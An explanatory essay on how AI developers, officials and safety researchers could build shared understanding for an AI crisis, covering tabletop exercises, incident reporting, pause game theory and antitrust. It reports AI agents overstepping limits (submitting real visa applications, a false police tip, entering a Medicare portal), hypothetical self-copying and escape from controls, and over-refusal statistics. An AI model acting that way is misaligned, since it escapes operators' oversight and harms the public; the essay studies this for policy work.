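Some of these disagreements are partly about words. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The Forecasting Research Institute's version must outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) instead forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers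 than stop using AI for coding. Someone could expect one of these in two years and another in 20 without contradicting themselves.

People can also agree on an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AIs would develop self-preservation drives, although most did not know the term "instrumental convergence". People also use the same word, "guardrail", for a law, a safety feature and, in Trump's post, a president. Planners can fix much of this with little effort, as Firth and colleagues did with a handout and a few minutes' explanation.

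Other disagreements are about facts, such as whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI. Evidence may eventually settle these, but perhaps not before a crisis. Planners can still agree on what they would do if something happened, even if they disagree about how likely it is. For example, a developer and an official might decide that if an AI system copies itself to an outside computer without permission, the developer will shut it down and phone the official within an hour. Like the anaesthetists' limit on attempts to insert a breathing tube, this agreement would spare them an argument during the crisis.

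Disagreements about values would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose two people think training a more powerful AI carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. One would stop, while the other would continue because China might train one first. If they also agree on how likely that is, more evidence won't resolve their disagreement, but they can still bargain or settle in advance who will decide.

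It is often hard to tell whether people disagree about how large the dangers of AI are or about how much weight to give them. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure justifies recklessness, while Trump stresses staying ahead of China, and either kind of disagreement could explain the difference. A planner could find out which it is by asking each side what it would do if the other were right about the facts.

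### How to measure agreement

None of these surveys used the tools of team research, and group averages cannot show whether an official could predict what a developer would do. A researcher could adapt the method that Lim and Klein used with soldiers. For example, 30 people from each of the three groups could rate how closely related 12 concepts are, such as "stolen model", "pause in training", "public warning" and "China's progress". Each person would rate 66 pairs.

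The researcher would then compare every pair of networks, 435 within each group and 900 between any two groups. If two officials typically scored 0.25 with each other but only 0.10 with a developer, the groups would have different mental models. If both scores were 0.15, the main problem would be disagreement among individuals, and a meeting between one official and one developer would reveal little about their colleagues. Because each person belongs to many pairs, the scores are not independent. The researcher could allow for this by shuffling the group labels thousands of times and counting how often a gap that large appears by chance.

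Accuracy is harder to measure, because nobody is an expert on a kind of crisis that has never happened. But some questions have right answers, such as who has the legal power to order a company to switch off a model, or how long the shutdown would take. Researchers could also ask people to predict another group's answers, then compare those predictions with the group's actual answers. This would come closer than measuring similarity to testing what a pilot and a flight officer need. An official and a developer who disagree about the danger can still coordinate if each knows what the other will do.

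Ratings don't record people's reasons, so participants should also rank possible actions in a few imagined crises and explain their choices. The answers would need to be confidential, because rivals and officials may want to hide their views. The sample should be the people who would make the decisions in a crisis, even though they are the hardest to recruit. To test whether joint planning helps, the researcher could randomly assign some participants to plan together first and others to wait, then measure everyone's views again before the second group starts.

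## What have joint exercises for an AI crisis achieved so far?

Exercises about AI crises have exposed gaps in governments' plans, and two exercises helped produce a guide for sharing information about cyberattacks on AI systems. But nobody seems to have measured whether any exercise gave developers, safety researchers and officials a more similar or more accurate understanding of a crisis. Most of the exercises lacked at least one of those groups.

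### What exercises can teach

In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles and discuss how to respond to a fictional crisis as it unfolds. For example, officials might hear that an AI system has copied itself to computers abroad, argue about what to do, and then learn that the developer's first account was wrong. The format is cheap and safe. But participants only discuss their actions, so they won't discover that a shutdown takes six hours or that the emergency phone number is out of date.

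Much of the learning from an exercise may come in the debrief. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples with 2,136 people. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average, which they put at about 25 per cent. An effect that size would put the average team that held a debrief ahead of about three in four that did not. The benefit was similar in simulations and in real work. However, debriefs may help less in a real AI crisis if it differs greatly from the one people rehearsed.

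The evidence on tabletop exercises is weaker. Reviews of emergency preparedness have found that most evaluations ask participants whether they were satisfied or feel more confident, and few test how participants perform later. The army staff who rated their own planning highest showed that confidence is a poor substitute for measured performance. Manchester's emergency services had also practised together before the arena bombing.

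### Companies and agencies rehearse a cyberattack

The clearest example of a joint exercise took place in June 2024, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 AI experts to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services took part, as did several firms that sell security for AI systems. Government participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense. CISA called it the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents.

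The group worked through a cybersecurity incident involving a system that used AI and discussed how their organizations would share information and act together. Participants thought such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

CISA then drafted a playbook to guide companies and agencies that choose to share information about AI-related cyber incidents. A second exercise tested the draft on AI companies and on operators of critical infrastructure who use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. It released the finished playbook in January 2025.

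These exercises could have taught participants whom to contact in another organization and what that person would need to know. The playbook can pass some of this on to people who weren't there, which matters because participants change jobs. But the exercises were about cybersecurity, and the company executives the agency quoted mostly worked in security, technology or policy. The people who would decide whether to shut down a misbehaving model may not have attended. The agency's published list of participants includes no independent AI safety research group.

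### Officials respond without the developers

RAND, a US research institute, has run a series of "Day After" exercises, in which participants advise a government just after a crisis begins. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else.

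The participants lacked what Rico and colleagues call a common team situation model. An adviser who blames China may want to threaten retaliation, while one who blames a rogue AI may want China's help to contain it. Participants wanted faster ways to identify the attacker and a detailed response plan before any crisis. Some thought an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue AI really had spread as far as the scenario described.

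The ten runs that Shenk and colleagues describe involved 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while governments and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants disagreed about how much AI changed the biological threat and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Repeating the scenario shows which arguments keep coming up, whereas a single run may reflect one persuasive participant.

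*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, July 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. If the government acted against the developer, it would be admitting a mistake and harming a company it had supported. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

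The officials had no agreed threshold for when such attacks became a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They concluded that governments should set thresholds in advance. That is plausible, but no group had a threshold, so the exercises don't show how much time one would save. Officials might still have argued about whether the attacks had crossed it.

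The officials also found that they depended on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. They wanted developers to share information reliably, and they wanted their own experts to check it. Because all the participants were policymakers, the exercise could show that they needed information from a developer, but not what a real developer could tell them within an hour.

### Playing someone else's part

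In Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI, two teams usually play governments and two play technology companies. Each team chooses its actions without knowing what the others will do that turn, and a facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

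In the games, companies tended to stress safety to governments but often gave it low priority in private. Governments tended to react slowly, and players often stole one another's AI models. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between parties with strong reasons to compete.

This kind of role-play resembles cross-training, because a company employee who plays the president has to deal with a president's problems. The facilitators thought players came away understanding better what other parties want and what limits them. But players usually learn about a government or a company from other players' guesses, rather than from someone who knows the job, as they would in cross-training. Many Western players were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and the facilitators weren't sure that the confident players were accurate. Even Americans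 struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

A game like this could therefore make players' mental models more similar without making them more accurate. The games also did little to introduce the parties to one another, because in 38 of the 43 the players came from an existing group, such as a university course or a think tank. Only four of those groups were from AI companies, and their staff would mostly have played with colleagues.

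The findings come from three facilitators who helped design the game and also wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and mention a separate study that would use surveys and interviews to find out how the game affected players.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how AI might escape human control. Players took roles such as the head of an AI company, the US president or the AI systems themselves. The games helped the group develop its scenario, but that doesn't show what the players learned or whether they would cooperate better in a crisis.

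### What the companies rehearse on their own

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies had been privately working through what might follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

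Curi describes no exercise that the companies held with each other or with officials. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, which sounds like an internal exercise. Anthropic declined to comment.

Most of the planning Curi describes concerns the political fallout. The executives expect a public revolt and want to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards, so they mainly try to educate members of Congress. This could still help in a crisis if politicians learn more about AI. But a company trying to shape the law has a reason to leave out facts that would support stricter rules, and teaching Congress how AI works doesn't settle who would shut down a dangerous system. OpenAI's exercises may cover the crisis response, though OpenAI doesn't say so in its brief statement.

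The companies have privately discussed with one another creating a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), although competition law limits what rivals can agree on.

### Which mental models could these exercises have built?

Cannon-Bowers and colleagues' four models give a way to compare the exercises. The table lists what participants had a chance to learn, which may be more than they learned.

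| Exercises | Participants | Knowledge they could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Experts from companies and US agencies | Team interaction: who tells whom, and what they need to know |
| RAND in the US | Officials, analysts and other experts | Task: possible responses and what each assumes |
| RAND in Europe | Senior officials | Task: what to decide first. Team interaction: what they need from a developer |
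| Intelligence Rising | Mostly students, researchers and staff of think tanks or companies | Team: what other parties want, as players imagine it |
| OpenAI's own | The company's teams | Task: possibly how the company would respond |

Joint exercises have probably done least to build participants' knowledge of one another. The first CISA exercise lasted four hours, and games of Intelligence Rising averaged less than five hours. By comparison, complications kept falling over the first 15 operations that a surgeon and an assistant did together. An exercise can at least introduce an official to the person who would answer the phone at an AI developer, but only if both attend.

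None of the organizers appears to have published a measure of participants' mental models before and after an exercise. In a simple ten-minute version, each participant could write down whom they would contact first in a given crisis and what that person would do next. The organizers could then compare the prediction with what that person says they would do. Asking again six months later would show how much participants remembered.

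### A task force with 120 days

The US government's main effort to prepare is now the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune, its leaders include Jay Clayton, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its charter, which it adopted on 15 October 2026, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over AI models. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that it is also reportedly supposed to recommend how Washington should respond to AI incidents.

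The task force's first concern was getting companies to report what goes wrong. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real website, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The task force then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force warned companies it would not tolerate late reports, but discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is to build the reporting system.

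The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident". Hoefer explains that in such an incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and those actions compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, that is a different kind of event. The guidance also defines a near-miss as an event that could have become a control incident but did not.

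Like the common terms in the Incident Command System, these definitions should prevent some misunderstandings, but they don't set the threshold that the European officials lacked. The visa applications seem to count as a control incident, and so would an AI agent shutting down a power grid, so an official told only that a control incident has occurred still has to work out how serious it is.

A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring a report within an hour of discovery would have saved days, but it wouldn't have shortened the roughly two months before anyone noticed.

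Companies may also hesitate to report incidents candidly, because their reports could help someone sue or prosecute them. The task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If companies do report small incidents often, they may get some of the practice that exercises are meant to provide, because a developer that regularly calls the same official about minor problems will know whom to call in a crisis.

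### Plans for the crunch

One argument for planning early is that the hardest decisions about AI could come close together. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Such an explosion would leave little time between the first clear warning and a transformed world. Writers on AI safety later called such a period "crunch time". In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led a foundation that funds AI safety research, proposed "nearcasting", or asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world much like today's. Planners can work on that question without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive.

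Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies focus mostly on preventing a disaster and include few plans for coordinating with others if prevention fails. Without such plans, the parties would have their most important conversations for the first time during the crisis, or act without knowing how the others were reasoning.

Mengesha proposes a registry of plans, run by a public authority. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for each of a set of imagined crises, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. For example, a developer might plan to switch off a stolen model for all its customers, while an electricity company plans to use the same model to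 defend its network. Each plan makes sense alone, but someone reading both could see the conflict.

The registry would aim to give each party the kind of knowledge about the others that a pilot needs about a flight officer. Mengesha supports the idea with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people contributed less to preventing a disaster when they were unsure where the danger point lay. But filed plans would only tell the parties how others intend to respond, so they would still be unsure how close the danger was.

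Companies have reasons to resist precise plans, which reduce their freedom to change course and weaken their position in negotiations. They might also file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out, which could make everyone feel safer than they are. Mengesha suggests that companies could deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

Others would borrow from existing emergency systems. The essay *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance*, by someone with five years in humanitarian response, points to the "cluster" system that aid organizations set up after their poor response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. One agency leads on shelter, another on health, and so on, so that arriving organizations know whom to coordinate with. Interest in such planning extends to China, where, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic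 AI Risk* (2025), authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks.

Mengesha thinks a registry could start small, in one country or among a few companies. It would need a set of scenarios, willing participants, someone to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises to test them. The second CISA exercise did something similar on a small scale by testing a draft playbook with the people who would have to use it.

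## Do the findings hold between rivals whose interests conflict?

In most of the studies described so far, the members of a team won or lost together. Two pilots share one aircraft, and a surgeon gains nothing if the anaesthetist fails. Even in the multiteam experiments, the separate teams served a common goal. Two AI developers may both want to avoid a catastrophe, but each also wants to have the better model, and one may profit when the other delays. Predicting one another helps people coordinate when they want the same thing, but it may help one of them take advantage of the other when they don't.

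### Two developers and an alarming result

Suppose two developers, A and B, each run a test in which their newest model tries to escape its controls. Without knowing the other's decision, each must decide whether to pause training. Game theorists describe such a choice with a table of payoffs, numbers that show how much each side values each outcome. In this invented example, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

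| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, though any of them could leave to catch a hare. Both developers do best if both pause and find out what went wrong. A developer that pauses alone falls behind without removing the danger, because the other model is still in training. So each wants to pause if the other will and to continue if the other won't.

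If p is the probability that B pauses, A's expected payoff is 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from continuing. Pausing is better only if p is above two-thirds. If each developer thinks the other is as likely to continue as to pause, both will continue, although both would be better off if both paused. Planning together could solve this by giving each a good reason to expect the other to pause.

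A promise to pause may not be a good enough reason to expect a pause. A does better when B pauses, whether A pauses too (4 instead of 0) or continues (3 instead of 2). So A has a motive to promise a pause even if it secretly means to continue, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out about such games in 1990. The developers would also need a way to check, such as letting an outsider see whether the computers are still training.

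Now suppose that continuing while the other pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the lead would win most of the market.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A continues | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. They therefore get 2 each when they could have had 4. They might understand each other perfectly and still get this result, because A gains by continuing even when A is certain that B will pause.

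The developers have to change the payoffs to get out of the dilemma. If a developer that continued while the other paused had to forfeit 2, its payoff would fall from 5 to 3, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

Expecting to face the same choice again can also help. Suppose each decision has an even chance of being followed by another, which means one more on average. Suppose also that a developer never pauses again after being betrayed. If both keep pausing, each can expect 4 now and 4 later, or 8 in total. A developer that betrays the other gets 5 now and can expect 2 later, or 7 in total. With these payoffs, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of another decision is above one in three.

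Cooper and Kagel (2022) had teams and individuals play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Teams cooperated slightly less than individuals in the early games but significantly more in later ones, and a team that had switched to cooperating rarely switched back. But these players could learn from one game to the next. In a crunch period, a developer might think its current decision will settle who wins, and then the threat of losing future cooperation would not deter it from defecting.

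Whether real developers face a stag hunt or a dilemma depends partly on how dangerous they think the technology is, and they disagree about that. It also depends on how much they care about beating each other. A developer that cares only about its lead over its rival would continue even in the stag hunt, where continuing alone puts it 3 ahead and pausing alone puts it 3 behind.

### Experiments with mixed motives

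A crisis might suddenly give rivals a reason to cooperate. *Cutthroat cooperation* (Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2006) examined teams whose members had competed for rewards and then began to share them. These teams went on behaving much like competitive teams. They were fast but made less accurate decisions, partly because they shared less information than other cooperative teams. Switching from cooperation to competition was easier. According to Larsen's summary, *Cutthroat Cooperation*, people who had competed had got into the habit of keeping information from their co-workers.

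Planning may help to break that habit. *Cutthroat cooperation* (Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2009), a follow-up with 75 teams of four, again found that a history of competition made teams perform worse under cooperative rewards. The disadvantage disappeared when members discussed and allocated their roles. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for joint planning between rivals, but the researchers had already made the rewards cooperative. Developers in a crisis would still be competing for customers, and continuing competition made it harder for the card players in *Meeting the challenge of workplace change* to update their shared mental models.

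Negotiators have partly conflicting interests, so they resemble AI developers more closely. *Shared cognition as a product of, and precursor to, shared identity* (2007), by Roderick Swaab and colleagues, reports three experiments on "integrative" agreements, in which each party gives way on what matters less to it in return for more of what matters most. For example, one developer might accept a later release date if the other lets it keep its training methods secret.

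In one experiment, negotiators who identified more strongly with the group beforehand developed a more similar understanding, and then reached better agreements. In another, researchers made the negotiators' understanding more or less similar. Greater similarity led people to identify more with the group, which led to better agreements. Because the researchers controlled the shared understanding directly, the second experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than most studies of shared mental models provide. But it applies to finding a deal that suits everyone, not to keeping the deal when one side would gain by breaking it.

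Rivals may not need to feel like one group to find such a deal. Schei, Rognes and De Dreu (2008) told 228 students in three-person negotiations to be either cooperative or individualistic. All-individualist groups achieved the highest joint gains, although all-cooperative groups were the most satisfied. Perhaps the individualists kept looking for a better deal when a cooperative group would have settled.

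Withholding information can be a sensible response to how an organization rewards people. Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013), in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, describe a common explanation of why the FBI and CIA did not share leads that might have prevented the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this view, each agency thought only one of them would get credit for stopping an attack, so sharing a lead meant helping a competitor.

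High stakes don't necessarily make people more cooperative. Uhlmann and Barnes studied professional basketball, where players want their team to win but also want to score themselves. Players cooperated less in playoff games, the most important of the season, although this hurt their teams. Players who scored more later got better contracts.

### What AI companies have shared

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Both relaxed some of their safeguards so that the tests would work. OpenAI (2025) published unflattering results about Anthropic's models, including that they refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether they made up facts. It also acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement in OpenAI's models, for example in how readily they cooperated with misuse.

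The exercise shows that two rivals can examine each other and publish what they find. But they risked little, because they tested only models that were already released. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released a newer one, GPT-5. In a crisis, the alarming result would probably come from an unreleased model, and revealing that result could show a competitor how far ahead the developer was.

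In December 2026, the two companies cooperated on something more sensitive. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government, had consulted it about what to disclose and when, and were not publishing their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) called the joint statement rare. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that it followed a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets.

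On this subject, the companies' interests are close to those in a stag hunt. Both need to replace the cryptography in their own systems, which they now plan to do by the middle of 2027, and a panic would have hurt them both. They also had the government to coordinate them. The companies didn't say whether they had shared their findings with each other.

The US government and two AI companies seem to have disagreed about whether to slow cryptography research. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) describes a request from the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency. The companies announced no pause. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs." This is the reasoning of a prisoner's dilemma in which an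 agreement between the two American companies would not bind a third player.

The Paris Call, a declaration that governments and AI companies signed in November 2026, has the same limitation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

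Developers who signed the declaration promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training. That would make it easier to pause, but they didn't agree on a common level of risk at which they would pause. They only recognized the value of sharing news of serious incidents with one another and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks effective enforcement. The declaration probably changes the developers' payoffs very little, although a company that broke a public promise might damage its reputation somewhat.

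### Telling a government bad news

Companies and governments can also have conflicting interests, as when a company has to report its own mistake. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model got into a restricted part of a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). But the company did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the access. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* that the prime minister called this "way too long".

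Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) draws on reports in the Guardian and elsewhere, and its timeline helps to separate the causes.

| Period | Approximate length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to mid-August | 58 days | OpenAI had not noticed |
| Mid-August to 10 September | 26 days | OpenAI knew and was investigating |
| 10 to 22 September | 12 days | The government had the email but had not contacted OpenAI for details |

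A conflict of interest could explain only the second period. A company has an obvious reason to put off admitting that its model broke into a government system. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, in early September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

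The third period looks more like an ordinary coordination failure. OpenAI emailed news of the breach to a public inbox that agency staff checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September, but the agency took four more days to tell the country's cybersecurity authority. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays inside the government. A single joint exercise might have taught each side whom to call, but it would not have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner or changed its reasons for waiting.

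A company may have more reason to be careful about what it tells a government that can block its products. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licence requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

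Early access should give officials a more accurate picture of a model before a crisis and let them learn how its developer works. But if officials may use what they learn to stop a release, the developer has a reason to show them as little as it can. This is harder to judge because, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the government was still refusing in early November to release information about how the arrangement works. If developers knew what officials would do with a worrying test result, they could at least weigh the risk of being candid.

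### The limits of competition law

Even if both developers wanted to pause, they might worry about whether agreeing to do so would be legal. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to limit output are among the most suspect, and an agreement to pause the development of new models could look like one.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit could make lawyers more cautious about letting executives discuss such an agreement, though it doesn't show that one existed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks,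 while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for some purposes, since competitors can usually exchange information about accidents or testing methods with much less legal risk than they would run by agreeing to stop work. The law therefore leaves more room for planning that builds a common understanding than for the agreement that a stag hunt requires. If a government ordered both developers to pause, they would avoid much of the antitrust problem because they would not be making the agreement themselves.

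### What bound the nuclear operators

US nuclear power companies learned to share safety knowledge after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, in which a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Much the same had happened 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators discovered the leak in time. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors wanted it to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

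Later in 1979, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It collects reports of mishaps from every plant and shares the lessons among them. Its inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but lets the companies' chief executives see how they compare with one another.

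Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies feared that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Under federal law, every reactor operator may also have to help pay for a major accident at another company's plant, and the industry's own insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. A company that ignored INPO therefore had much to lose, like a developer that must forfeit 2 for continuing alone.

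Peer pressure needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its managers to fix the problems. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment, and its top executives soon left. US plants became safer during this period, but the government was also tightening its rules, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

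AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' fears, since their executives think a catastrophe would cause a revolt against the whole industry. But most electricity companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they could tell another company about a faulty valve without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and explaining why a model misbehaved could reveal how they trained it. They also have no common insurer that can punish a careless developer. Stan reports that President Trump called the accord US AI leaders signed with him in September 2026 "morally binding".

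### Allies at work, rivals in the market

Safety researchers might cooperate better than the companies that employ them. Many know one another, some have worked for more than one developer, and they often share a fear of what AI could do. Their employers also have less reason to keep safety research secret than to keep secret research that makes models more capable. A rival's accident could bring strict rules for all developers, so a developer can benefit from making its rivals safer.

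Safety research and commercial research overlap. Researchers developed a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers partly to make it safer, and the method later helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Safety researchers also rarely have the final say on whether to pause. Two of them may predict each other very well and still be wrong about what their chief executives will do. In the AI race games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, cooperation usually required intervention from above, and players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down.

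Planning together could also teach a developer how to exploit a rival. Suppose developer A tells developer B during an exercise that a certain test result would make it stop training for about two months. B would then know how long it would have to catch up, and when to approach A's customers. If A expects B to think this way, it may stay vague or describe a plan it doesn't intend to follow. B would then leave the exercise with a less accurate mental model of A and more confidence in that model.

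Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that companies share information that has no implications for competition or national security, such as methods for explaining what a model is doing. This is a sensible start, but much of the information people would need in a crisis, such as how capable an unreleased model is, has implications for both.

A neutral organizer could solve part of this problem by privately asking each developer which results would make it pause if the other did too. The organizer would then tell them only which results were on both lists, so neither would learn anything else about the other's plans. That might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma each developer would have a reason to list many results and then keep training, unless someone could check whether it had paused.
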